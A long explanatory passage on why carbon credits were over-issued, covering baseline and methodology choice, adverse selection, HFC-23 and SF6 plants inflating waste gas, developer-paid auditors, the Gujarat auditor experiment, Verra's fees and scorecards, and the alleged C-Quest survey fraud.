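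A check on the maps' accuracy could have narrowed this choice. The usual score, the Figure of Merit, measures how well the clearing on a simulated map overlaps with the actual clearing, from 0% to 100%. The original versions of the two methodologies required a minimum score of 40% to 80%, depending on the type of landscape. Later versions set a much lower threshold. An earlier review of nine projects found that the best map scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%, yet all nine baselines passed validation. High scores are rare in this kind of modelling, so enforcing the original rule might have excluded nearly every project. But a map that scores below 1% gives almost no information about which forest people would have cleared.

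Another methodology fits an S-shaped curve to past clearing. Such a curve bends upwards early on, so the forecast can rise steeply in a project's first years. It can also jump at the starting date for purely mathematical reasons. This is the methodology that set no numerical limit on how much the reference area could differ from the project area. The Congolese project that used it had a reference area about 650 kilometres away, which apparently had more people and was closer to major markets.

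Of the 28 alternative baselines, 23 were lower than the official ones. If each official baseline had been an arbitrary pick from the eight available, about 14 alternatives would have been lower, and the chance of 23 or more would be about 3%. This doesn't prove that developers chose their methods to get more credits. The comparison is rough because the official baselines also used different data, and it covers only four projects. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigns against weak credits, funded the research. Swinfield and colleagues did a similar exercise and found that, for most projects, developers could have got a more credible estimate by using another approved methodology, or the same one with different settings.

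### Joining because the baseline is generous

Developers can still choose whether to take part even when they can't choose the method. This leads to what economists call adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom its terms are too generous.

California's forest programme is a fairly clear example of excess credits coming from baselines, because landowners had little influence over the regional averages that determined most of them. The programme does not allow a baseline below the average carbon stock for the region, and about 90% of projects reported one within 5% of that minimum. Badgley and colleagues recalculated the averages using only forests with similar tree species. They concluded that 30 million of the 102 million credits they examined, or 29.4%, were excess (90% interval 20.1% to 37.8%). At the market price of $13.67 per credit,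 the excess was worth about $410 million.

The regional average for the Southern Cascades combined wet and dry forests, although an acre of tanoak typically holds 192 tonnes of carbon dioxide and an acre of ponderosa pine 60. The carbon-rich western area holds 31.5 tonnes per acre more than that average, so an owner of 10,000 typical acres there could receive roughly 315,000 credits, worth $4.3 million, without planting a tree or cancelling a harvest. One project, mostly tanoak and Douglas fir, got about half its credits this way.

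The 29.4% covers only the error in the averages and leaves out landowners who would have kept their trees anyway, so it is compatible with the previous section's finding that these projects had no significant effect. Stapp and colleagues, in one of the studies that Probst and colleagues reviewed, found that owners of enrolled land had been harvesting less than others for decades before they joined. Their forests had accumulated more carbon than average, and the programme then paid them for the difference.

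Wind farms enrolled in the Clean Development Mechanism for a similar reason, although the generous rule was the additionality test rather than a regional average. Calel and colleagues, whose work Probst and colleagues also reviewed, studied 1,350 Indian wind farms, 472 of which had credits. They looked for farms that investors had built without credits even though these had less wind, lower output for their size or a longer connection to the grid than farms with credits. Investors would probably have built the better farms without credits too.

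By this test, about half of the farms with credits would have been built anyway. That is probably an underestimate, because the method identifies only the most obvious cases. The test could be wrong about a particular farm if the owner of the worse site had an advantage that the data don't show, such as unusually cheap finance. But the Chinese evidence in the previous section points the same way.

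Projects that change nothing cost their owners almost nothing, so they can make up much of a programme even when they are uncommon among eligible projects. Suppose 100 landowners could each earn $10,000 by claiming 1,000 credits, at $10 apiece, for not logging. Twenty never meant to log, so they lose nothing by joining, and all of them do. The other 80 would lose between $5,000 and $45,000 in timber income, with losses spread evenly over that range, so only the ten who would lose less than $10,000 join. The registry issues 30,000 credits for 10,000 tonnes of real reductions, an over-crediting ratio of 3, even though four fifths of the landowners would have logged without the payment.

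A regulator who knew about the 20 might cut every award by a fifth, to 800 credits. If everyone took part, the total would be right, since 100 × 800 = 80 × 1,000. But the award is now worth $8,000, so four of the ten who would have stopped logging drop out. The registry issues 26 × 800 = 20,800 credits for 6,000 tonnes. There are fewer bad credits than before, but the ratio of credits to tonnes has risen to about 3.5.

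A higher price works better in this example. At $20 a credit and 1,000 credits each, 30 of the would-be loggers join and the ratio falls to 1.7. Cheap credits mainly attract people who don't have to do anything to earn them. This helps explain the wind farms, for which credits were only a small extra.

### Making more gas in order to destroy it

In industrial gas projects, the plants that earned credits could raise their own baselines. HFC-23 is a by-product of making the coolant HCFC-22. Plants would otherwise have released the HFC-23, so a plant's baseline was the amount it generated, and burning all of it earned credits for the full amount.

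Under the accounting rules of the time, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. For each tonne of coolant,

credits = (tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of coolant) × 11,700

Plants typically generate between 0.015 and 0.04 tonnes of HFC-23 per tonne of coolant, depending partly on how carefully they run the process. Lambert Schneider, who studied these plants, says in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* that "you get thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed". A tonne of coolant therefore earns 176 credits at the low end of the range and 468 at the high end. At €10 per credit, running the plant badly earns about €2,900 more per tonne of coolant. The income from credits could exceed the cost of burning the gas and even the cost of making the coolant.

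The evidence that plants responded to this incentive is better than most evidence about offsets, because researchers could compare the same plants with and without it. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants in the Clean Development Mechanism generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. According to the campaign group Carbon Market Watch (2011), its request for a revision of the methodology led a UN panel to confirm major loopholes, and the mechanism's board suspended the methodology in 2010.

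Two Russian plants that made both HCFC-22 and SF6 provided an even clearer test. SF6 is a gas used in electrical equipment, and each tonne counted as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The plants earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in countries with their own emission targets. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) reports that two projects there at first used safeguards from the UN methodology that removed the reward for generating extra waste gas. In June 2011, the year after the UN suspension, the projects dropped the safeguards and backdated the change to January 2010.

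From the second quarter of 2011, waste gas jumped to unprecedented levels at both plants in these projects, for both gases. A third project, for SF6, never had the safeguards, and waste gas rose there too once it began. Most of the increase came from the plants generating more waste per tonne of product, so higher coolant sales can't explain it. For SF6, the amount eventually reached up to 85 times the international default value, according to Probst and colleagues. Kollmuss and colleagues put the excess at 28 to 33 million credits, or 66% to 79% of those issued for the periods without safeguards.

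The two projects' documents also changed. The original versions stated that the plants had already been burning some of their HFC-23 before they could earn credits, which should have lowered the baseline, but the revised versions stated that they had burned none in that period. A different auditor confirmed each version. The auditor who confirmed the revised version also missed periods in which a plant reported burning more HFC-23 than it had generated.

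But even a perfect gas meter would not have prevented the over-crediting. The plants did generate the gas and, for the most part, destroy it. The over-crediting came from the false assumption that they would have generated as much without credits. This also makes the case different from California, where the wet forests existed before anyone wrote the rules and landowners could profit without doing anything to harm the climate.

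Something similar could happen in forests. Under Verra's newer jurisdiction-wide rules, the baseline depends on average clearing in the preceding years. Swinfield and colleagues warn that expecting to join such a scheme could temporarily increase clearing, which would raise the baseline.

### How much selection can inflate an unbiased estimate

Choosing among approved methods can by itself produce large excesses, even if every method is unbiased and nobody alters the baseline. Suppose a project's true effect is μ, and each approved method estimates it with a normally distributed error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. A registry that tested any of these methods on many forests would find it correct on average.

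A developer who tries *n* methods with independent errors and reports the highest result will claim, on average,

expected claim = μ + *m* × σ

where *m* is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. If the typical error is as large as the true effect, so that σ = μ, the best of four methods gives μ + 1.03μ, about twice the truth.

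Selection into the programme works in much the same way. Suppose there is only one method, but developers can tell when it has overestimated their project, and enrol only then. The average error among those who enrol is the mean of the positive half of a normal distribution, σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ. With σ = μ again, their average claim is 1.80μ, which is 80% too high.

An error as large as the effect is modest for a baseline. The forest in the first section's worked example would have lost 400 hectares without the project, which really saved 100, so σ = μ means a typical error of 100 hectares, or 25% of the correct baseline. Swinfield and colleagues cite comparisons in jurisdictions without projects where actual clearing differed from ex ante predictions by as much as 100%. With a typical error of 75% of the baseline, or 300 hectares, the highest estimate from four methods would be 4.1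 times the real saving, which happens to equal the mean over-crediting ratio for forest projects. Selection among unbiased methods could therefore produce the whole ratio, though the match doesn't show that it did.

Real developers have less of an advantage than these calculations assume. Methods that use the same data tend to make the same errors, and if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the gain from choosing the best of four falls from 1.03σ to about 0.73σ. In the tests by West and colleagues, two of the methodologies gave almost the same baseline whenever both used the same mapping algorithm, so the seven alternatives they tested amounted to fewer than seven independent tries. Developers also can't know the exact error in their own baseline. If their estimate of it has a correlation of 0.5 with the actual error, selective enrolment inflates the average claim by 40% instead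 of 80%.

Both gains are proportional to σ, so halving the typical error halves the inflation. Removing the choice of method eliminates the first gain. Selective enrolment is harder to remove because it depends on what applicants know and the rule-maker doesn't, such as whether an owner ever intended to log. Voluntary markets don't enrol people at random. Swinfield and colleagues point out that enrolment would create no systematic bias if it were random with respect to future clearing.

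Accuracy on average therefore doesn't protect a certification system whose applicants can choose the measurement method. A registry could test four methods on randomly selected forests, correctly find that none was biased, let developers pick one, and still issue two credits for every real tonne. The same arithmetic applies when an applicant resubmits a file to an inconsistent AI verifier and keeps the best result.

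## Why did auditors approve inflated claims, and what makes auditors more truthful?

An auditor checked and approved each project before a registry issued any of these excess credits. Often the auditor had little choice, because the rules allowed the inflated baseline. But developers also choose and pay their auditors. In an experiment on Indian factories, auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected often reported pollution as legal when it wasn't. When researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors, false reports fell by 80%.

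The factory auditors in India measured pollution, and someone else could check their readings by measuring it again. A carbon project's baseline can't be checked this way because it is an estimate of what would have happened without the project, so the Indian remedy suits only part of a carbon auditor's job.

### What 95 bad projects can show

In July 2025, Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese argued in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets*, published in *Science*, that auditors whom developers select and pay can't guarantee that carbon credits are real. Giles once ran enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania.

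Their longer report looked at 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves. Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified all of them as seriously over-credited. According to a reply by the two authors, reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, the projects had gone through 305 audits, and 21 of Verra's 33 active auditors had taken part in at least one.

Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had picked 95 known failures out of 2,485 registered projects. It added that only four auditors had done most of the problematic validations, and that the affected projects were less than 4% of all validated projects. The auditors' trade body, the International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, complained of "selective sampling". Giles and Coglianese answered that they had never called the sample representative. They wanted to know whether a few careless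 firms or many firms had approved the worst projects.

That is a reasonable use of such a sample, but the count of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 95 projects had picked one of the 33 auditors at random, about 31 of the 33 would have been involved, since 33 × (32/33)^95 leaves fewer than two out. The actual number is lower, probably because a few firms do most of the work. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, for example, ten firms recently carried out about 99% of verifications, according to ICVCM's *Continuous Improvement Work Program report* (2026). (The ICVCM, or Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, sets minimum standards for registries. An expert working group wrote the report, and its views aren't necessarily the council's.)

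So the count shows that the problem wasn't limited to one or two rogue firms, but to judge the typical auditor we would need each firm's failure rate. A firm that approved four of the 95 projects among 200 jobs counts once towards the 21, and so does a firm that approved four among only five jobs. Verra's point about the four auditors also leaves out failure rates. If those four also did most of Verra's other validations, they may be no worse than the rest.

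A sample of failures also can't show how often auditors succeed. Suppose developers submit 1,000 inflated claims and auditors stop 900 of them. The other 100 become registered projects, and anyone who studies only those will find that auditors approved every one. Good records of refusals would help. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) calls for disclosure of failed verifications, and the ICVCM working group wants a shared database of rejections and negative opinions.

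Verra's 4% figure has the opposite flaw, because it counts only projects that somebody has already caught. Probst and colleagues estimated that less than 16% of credits were real. Their estimate didn't start from a list of known failures, and it suggests that auditors routinely approved inflated claims. But it can't show how much of the inflation came from bad auditing and how much came from bad rules.

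### Pressure, bias and lax rules

An auditor might approve an inflated claim because they want to keep the client, because they unconsciously tend to see things the client's way, or because the claim follows the rules.

The commercial pressure is easy to describe. Auditors compete for developers' business, and one who rejects a large share of a client's credits is unlikely to be hired again. Suppose that refusing a claim would cost the auditor future profits of *F* from that client. If the auditor approves the claim instead, there is a chance *p* that somebody later proves the approval wrong, which would cost the auditor *L* in lost accreditation and reputation. Honesty pays only if

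*p* × *L* > *F*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a client is worth $50,000 to an auditor and accreditation is worth $2 million. The chance of exposure, *p*, then has to be above 2.5% to deter a false approval. That may be achievable for a stove that a second visitor would find broken, but *p* is close to zero for a baseline. Even when researchers discredit a project, its auditors may not suffer. Kariba, a forest project in Zimbabwe, may have received 30 times the credits it deserved. In *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*, a podcast transcript from the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy, Giles says that four auditors approved the project and that all four were still auditing.

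Auditors can also be biased unconsciously, without any calculation of this kind. Giles and Coglianese describe laboratory experiments in which researchers told auditors to imagine that they were working for one side of a made-up transaction. The auditors' judgements moved towards that side even though no client was paying them. In another experiment, researchers hoped to reduce the bias by making financial auditors explain their reasoning to a small panel, but this made the bias worse.

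Carbon audits leave a lot of room for this. Giles told Mongabay (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025) that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit. Small biases add up if they all go in the same direction. The forest in the first section would have lost 400 hectares without its project and lost 300 with it. If its baseline is the product of twenty assumptions and the auditor accepts a value 2% too high for each, the baseline comes out 49% too high (1.02^20 = 1.49), at 594 hectares. The developer then gets credit for 294 hectares instead of 100. If the twenty errors were random, they would mostly cancel, and the baseline would typically be off by only about 9%.

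The rules are another reason auditors approved inflated claims. The trade body says auditors check whether a project conforms to the methodology, while issuing credits is "the responsibility of the program operator", meaning the registry. Verra likewise says that an auditor's job is not to invent the rules. The ICVCM working group broadly agrees, and notes that outsiders often mistake an audit for a judgement on a project's overall quality.

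This defence is strong for forests. The rules allowed such a wide range of baselines that an auditor with no stake in the outcome could still have approved many inflated ones. In California, the programme itself set the regional averages, so auditors had even less to object to.

This defence is only partial. Under Verra's own definition, validation includes judging whether a project's assumptions about the future are reasonable, so auditors had grounds to question an implausible forecast. Some mistakes would have been mistakes under any rules. For example, an auditor in Russia missed that a plant had reported burning more waste gas than it generated. And according to Giles and Coglianese, Verra has claimed that auditors "ensure that a project's climate impacts are real", which is a much bigger promise than checking conformity.

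In its reply about the 95 projects, Verra blames the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by the developer and the forest cases largely on older rules that it has since replaced. It accepts that auditors performed badly only in the rice cases, and it suspended four auditors over 37 projects. This fairly describes what went wrong in each category, but it doesn't explain why auditors didn't catch the fraud or challenge the forecasts.

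Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. The causes also reinforce one another, because loose rules let a biased auditor approve more inflated claims without breaking them. The causes still need different remedies. If a neutral party paid auditors, they would face less commercial pressure and perhaps be less biased, but an honest auditor following a lax methodology would still approve too many credits. Benedict Probst, who led the 2024 assessment, told Mongabay that "even if you fix the audits, you still often have flawed methodologies".

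The ICVCM working group makes the same distinction for penalties. It suggests that auditors should share responsibility for severe over-issuance only where the methodology's calculation methods didn't cause it. This seems fair to auditors, but it would exempt them from responsibility for much of the over-crediting in forests.

### The Gujarat experiment

When Giles and Coglianese criticised the practice of developers paying their auditors, Verra asked, "Who else would?" Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues had already worked for two years with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test a different way of hiring and paying auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

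Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm each year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. The rules were quite strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

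The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
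- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced these repeat measurements (back-checks) in advance.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

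Late in the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The colleges found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%, so the auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as compliant | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |
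| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The dust readings (for particles in boiler smoke) are the clearest sign that auditors under the old system were making numbers up. These auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with most readings bunched right below it, but in the back-checks, 59% of readings were over it. The new system reduced this bunching but did not eliminate it.

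Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from better firms joining the new system. The firms knew how to measure pollution accurately and did so more often when the terms of the job favoured it.

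Giles and Coglianese cite the experiment with a misleading figure. In an extract from their editorial quoted in Slashdot's *More Than Half of Carbon Credit Auditors Have Signed Off*, they write that the reformed auditors reported emissions 50% to 70% higher. The phrase comes from the original paper's introduction, where the percentages are shares of the understatement. Auditors in the new system reported pollution 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, which closed 50% to 70% of the 0.30 standard deviation gap between reported and actual pollution.

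Plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre (one standard deviation was 203), compared with a legal limit of 30. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator also punished most severely.

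The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The estimated reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 0.5% or 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.14 or 0.11, though they give good reasons to think those readings were real. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

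Plants got all four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Two comparisons offer hints, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they suspected that back-checks could happen there too.

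The inequality above helps explain why the parts probably needed each other. Random assignment reduced *F* to almost nothing, since a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Back-checks raised *p*, and the bonus added a certain loss to *L*. Back-checks alone would have left auditors a reason to build a reputation for leniency. With only a higher fee, auditors could have kept the extra money or returned it to the client as a discount.

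The paper also covers credit ratings, where the borrower usually pays the agency. It cites a 2011 study of companies with two ratings, one from an agency the company paid and one from an agency investors paid. The ratings differed more when the agency the company paid plausibly had more business at stake. This suggests that the problem isn't limited to Gujarat, although the study wasn't an experiment.

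### What would carry over to carbon auditors

The Gujarat evidence applies most directly to inputs a second visitor could check, such as whether stoves are in use or how much carbon a forest plot holds. If the allegations against the cookstove developer are true, unannounced visits to a random fifth of its sampled households would have had a good chance of exposing the broken stoves.

A back-check would not catch an inflated baseline, because a second auditor would apply the same approved rules to the same reference area and arrive at the same figure. If there were a bonus for matching the back-check, both auditors would receive it. An independent quasi-experimental estimate would be a better benchmark, but such estimates often disagree about single projects, so tying auditors' pay to one research group's figures would make it depend partly on luck.

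The experiment also provides little evidence about unconscious bias. Reporting a reading within the legal limit for a chimney that nobody has tested can hardly be unconscious, and Gujarat's auditors had few ambiguous judgements to make. Random assignment might reduce bias in carbon audits by weakening an auditor's sense of working for the developer, but the laboratory experiments suggest that it takes very little to create that sense.

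There are also practical objections to random assignment and fixed fees. Renoster, a firm that rates carbon credits, proposed in 2024 that registries draw auditors at random from a pool and pay them from a global fund. According to Mongabay, Verra answered that random assignment would be "complicated" and that sending auditors from another region could double the cost of an audit. Carbon projects do vary much more than Gujarat's plants, most of which made textiles. The ICVCM working group considered fixed fees inappropriate because they could leave complex audits underfunded. Its report also cites a 2025 internal assessment that found only about 80 approved auditors across 14 crediting programmes, so there might be very few to draw from for an unusual project. These are reasons to use a qualified regional pool and set fees by project type, but they don't seem strong enough to justify letting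 the developer choose the auditor.

Renoster also suggested bonuses for auditors who detect overclaiming. But an auditor who earns a bonus for every rejected credit has a reason to reject good credits too, and nobody could prove the auditor wrong about a baseline, because it can't be observed. The Gujarat scheme was safer in this respect because it paid for accuracy in either direction.

The working group left payment by the registry out of its formal recommendations and warned that changing who pays doesn't by itself remove conflicts of interest. It proposed stricter rotation of auditors, a ban on auditing one's own consulting clients, larger payments before the outcome is known, and a rule against switching auditors while findings remain unresolved, which would close an obvious loophole. But Gujarat already had rotation, qualification requirements and severe penalties on paper when its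 auditors were misreporting 29% of readings. The group also called for site visits and checks on real-world conditions, which are closer to what Gujarat's new system added.

### Verra's auditor scorecards

Verra has chosen to keep the system in which developers pay their auditors, and to supervise the auditors more closely. It began scoring them in 2024, and in 2026 it published summary results for the reviews it closed in 2025.

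According to Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program (PMP)*, the public results by methodology show how many requests each auditor submitted, how many Verra returned and what percentage it approved. They also show the average number of findings (problems that Verra's reviewers raised) and how many rounds it took to deal with them. The full scorecards, which Verra doesn't publish, also draw on Verra staff's observations of auditors at work, sanctions, and feedback from the bodies that accredit auditors.

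Verra turns down many of the submissions it reviews. Verra's *Stakeholder Update Webinar* (2025) reports that in 2024 Verra approved 804 submissions (79%) under its main carbon standard and denied 168, while another 41 were withdrawn. An auditor whose files often fail this review is probably careless, which is useful for Verra to know.

A high approval rate is weak evidence that an auditor's credits are real. It shows only that Verra's staff usually reached the same conclusion when they applied the same methodology to the same documents. If the methodology allows an inflated baseline, the auditor and the reviewer can both follow it correctly and still approve inflated claims. Verra says its staff review every audit before it issues credits, so the 95 over-credited projects must have passed that review. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor's score depended on new physical measurements.

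The public figures also seem to omit refusals of bad claims, the most valuable thing an auditor can do. If the auditor refuses, the developer normally has nothing to submit, so the refusal can't improve the auditor's approval rate. An auditor who turned away half of all clients could have the same public figures as one who turned away nobody.

Verra also publishes results for broad categories, such as land-based projects, where it compares auditors with a benchmark calculated from all auditors' combined results. If every firm accepts the same inflated baselines, none will stand out. The category lists omit auditors below the benchmark and those with no closed reviews from that year, so readers can't tell from these lists alone whether a missing auditor performed poorly or was inactive. The results by methodology have no such cut-off. ICVCM's *Annual Assurance Report 2025* (2026) found no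 fundamental gaps in the registries it covered, but listed the routine monitoring of auditor oversight as a possible area for improvement.

Verra says the results should help developers choose an auditor. An honest developer may well use them to avoid a sloppy firm, but a developer with an inflated baseline can use the approval rate to find the firm whose files pass review most easily. The scores could then send more business to auditors who are good at satisfying reviewers, whether or not the credits they certify are real.

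Verra also planned to start including auditors' scores in its project risk ratings in mid-2025. This makes sense if the scores track accuracy, since staff could spend more time on weaker auditors' files. But if the scores mainly track how smoothly files pass review, one good score could lead to another, because reviewers would look less closely at that auditor's next file and find fewer problems.

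## How did registry design let errors through, and how were they corrected?

The same registry approves the methodologies, scores the auditors and issues the credits, and it earns most of its income from issuing credits. Developers can help write the methodologies, choose among them, and keep much of the underlying data private.

In the best-known failures, Verra acted only after journalists, researchers or the developer itself had reported problems. Its clearest correction was to cancel about five million credits from C-Quest Capital, a cookstove developer whose founder sat on Verra's board. Newer rules take some choices away from developers, but they still rely on forecasts that can be badly wrong.

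### Paid by the credit

Verra charges a fee for every credit it issues. These fees brought in $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue, according to *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. If stricter rules had halved the number of credits, Verra would have lost almost 40% of its revenue at the same fee. Registries also compete for developers, so a strict one can lose a whole project to a rival.

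Mandy Rambharos, who became Verra's chief executive in August 2024, called it offensive to suggest that the fee gives Verra a reason to be lenient. In a letter to the investigative news site Follow the Money, she wrote that Verra spends its fees on running and improving its programmes, and that it invests in better methodologies without regard to revenue. Even as a non-profit, though, Verra needs revenue to pay its staff. The fee figures show that it has an incentive to be lenient, but they don't prove that anyone at Verra acted on it.

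Verra also has a reason to be strict, because buyers leave a market they don't trust. Sales of voluntary credits fell from $1.9 billion in 2022 to $723 million in 2023, as reports of worthless credits spread. But the registry collects its fee when it issues a credit, while the loss of trust may come a decade later and can also hurt registries that had been careful.

One alternative is to charge buyers, as the newer registry Isometric does. Its flat fee depends on the type of project, not the number of credits. Ostfeld presents Isometric as a possible model but doesn't fully evaluate it. The flat fee removes the registry's reward for issuing more credits, but making buyers pay helps only if they care whether the credits are real. A company that mainly wants cheap credits for its annual report might prefer a registry that checks less carefully. Isometric also avoids some of the hardest baselines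 because it certifies only carbon removal, not forest protection.

### Who writes the rules, and who can check them

Anyone can propose a methodology to Verra, including a developer who plans to use it. Verra says it puts every draft through extensive review by its own staff, independent experts and the public. Involving developers makes some sense because they know much more than most reviewers about how stoves break or how loggers work. But they also know which formula would earn their own projects the most credits, and the reviewers start from the developer's draft.

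Developers and buyers also sit on Verra's board and advisory committees. In *Pervasive Conflicts of Interest in Carbon Markets Risk Undermining Climate Goals* (2025), Transparency International U.S. director Gary Kalman compares them to students "designing their own assignments and grading their own papers". The group acknowledges that Verra performs better than its competitors on some governance measures.

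When several methodologies exist, developers can pick the most generous one, and the earlier comparison of forest baselines found that this choice could change the result more than 14-fold. Verra told developers to make conservative estimates when uncertain, but a 2023 review of forest projects by Barbara Haya and colleagues, quoted by Ostfeld, found that they often used their freedom to get more credits instead. Verra's instruction is hard to enforce when the methodology explicitly permits less conservative options.

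Haya and colleagues blamed the worst over-crediting on poor work by developers and auditors rather than on the written requirements. This conflicts with the auditors' defence that they only applied the rules. The disagreement is partly about whether "be conservative" is a rule that an auditor can fail a project for breaking.

Outsiders could catch more inflated baselines if they could redo the calculations, but the same review found that registries did not require developers to release the data needed. Much of what developers do publish is in PDFs with no common format, so comparing hundreds of projects takes a lot of work. Verra plans to digitise its methodologies and project data, which should make checking projects easier if developers also have to publish their assumptions.

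### C-Quest's surveys

C-Quest distributed efficient stoves in Africa, Southeast Asia and Central America. Its founder and chief executive, Ken Newcombe, sat on Verra's board from 2007 until the end of 2023. In 2020, Verra adopted a cookstove methodology that Newcombe and colleagues had written, according to REDD-Monitor's *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation* (2024). The site quotes the criminal indictment, which alleges that Newcombe favoured this methodology because he believed it would earn C-Quest more credits than existing methodologies would.

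Rambharos told the Financial Times that a board seat "doesn't give you any advantage" because members still have to follow the rules, but that is a weak defence when the member's own company drafted them.

The formula depended on household surveys of how many stoves still worked and how much fuel they saved. The first section described the alleged rebuilding of broken stoves. *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme*, a 2024 press release from federal prosecutors in New York, describes alleged falsification of the survey results themselves. In August 2021, surveys for four projects in Malawi and Zambia showed only about half the reductions C-Quest had expected. Newcombe allegedly called this "a disaster for us". Tridip Goswami, who ran the company's carbon accounting, allegedly replied that the only option left was to "revise" the results. Prosecutors say Newcombe,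 Goswami and the chief operating officer, Jason Steele, then agreed to change the numbers and recruited an outsider to fill in survey forms to match.

The CFTC alleges that something similar happened in September 2022, when Newcombe gave an employee a target number of credits per household. The employee warned him that staff would have to alter the data to reach it. Staff altered the data, checked with Newcombe that the new result was high enough, and sent it to the registry. In November 2023 Newcombe allegedly signed a statement that the project's information was accurate.

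If these allegations are true, staff started with the number of credits they wanted and worked backwards to the survey results. A reviewer who put those results into the formula would have found the arithmetic correct. Verra says C-Quest tricked it, which is consistent with the prosecutors' account. But a registry that mostly reviews documents is easy to trick with false ones.

### How the problem came out

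From what is known, the disclosure came from people inside C-Quest, not from its auditors or the registry. According to the CFTC, others at the company discovered the fraud in late 2023 and raised it with Newcombe, who denied or played down his role. Channel 4 News (2024) reports that it broadcast an investigation into carbon credit trading that December, though it isn't clear whether this influenced what followed.

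In early 2024 a committee of C-Quest's non-executive directors hired a law firm to review the company. In June C-Quest announced that it had reported Newcombe's alleged wrongdoing to the US authorities and Verra, according to Caproasia's *Carbon Offset Developer C-Quest Capital Reports Wrongdoings* (2024). Verra's *C-Quest Capital Statement* announced the suspension of 27 projects, one of which turned out not to have been registered. Newcombe denied wrongdoing and called the allegations part of a plot by a major investor to take over the company, according to Carbon Pulse's *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations* (2024).

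The company had good reason to disclose the misconduct. Prosecutors chose not to charge it, partly because it did so before they knew about the misconduct, and partly because it cooperated, fired the employees involved and agreed to cancel the excess credits. The directors also had access to internal emails, which an auditor would not normally see.

### What Verra's recount corrected

In October 2024 Verra finished reviewing 22 of the 26 registered projects. It lowered the claimed reductions for all of them, including three that had not yet received credits.

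| Projects | Credits issued | Excess credits | Excess share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malawi, Project 2 | 4,444,642 | 2,035,142 | 46% |
| Malawi, first project | 2,803,221 | 1,307,556 | 47% |
| Zimbabwe, first project | 1,249,487 | 471,945 | 38% |
| The other 16 with credits | 7,328,269 | 1,190,272 | 16% |
| Total | 15,825,619 | 5,004,915 | 32% |

The two Malawi projects account for two thirds of the excess. Their revised reductions are a little over half the original claims, which fits the survey results that allegedly alarmed Newcombe, although prosecutors don't name the four projects involved. These totals also rule out the claim in Ostfeld's report that the alleged fraud produced tens of millions of credits. Prosecutors put it at millions of credits, worth tens of millions of dollars.

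REDD-Monitor complained that Verra had not explained how it reached the revised figures. Verra probably put corrected data into the same methodology, since that is how it normally decides how many credits a project should have received. If so, the recount shows how far C-Quest departed from the methodology, but not whether the methodology itself was too generous.

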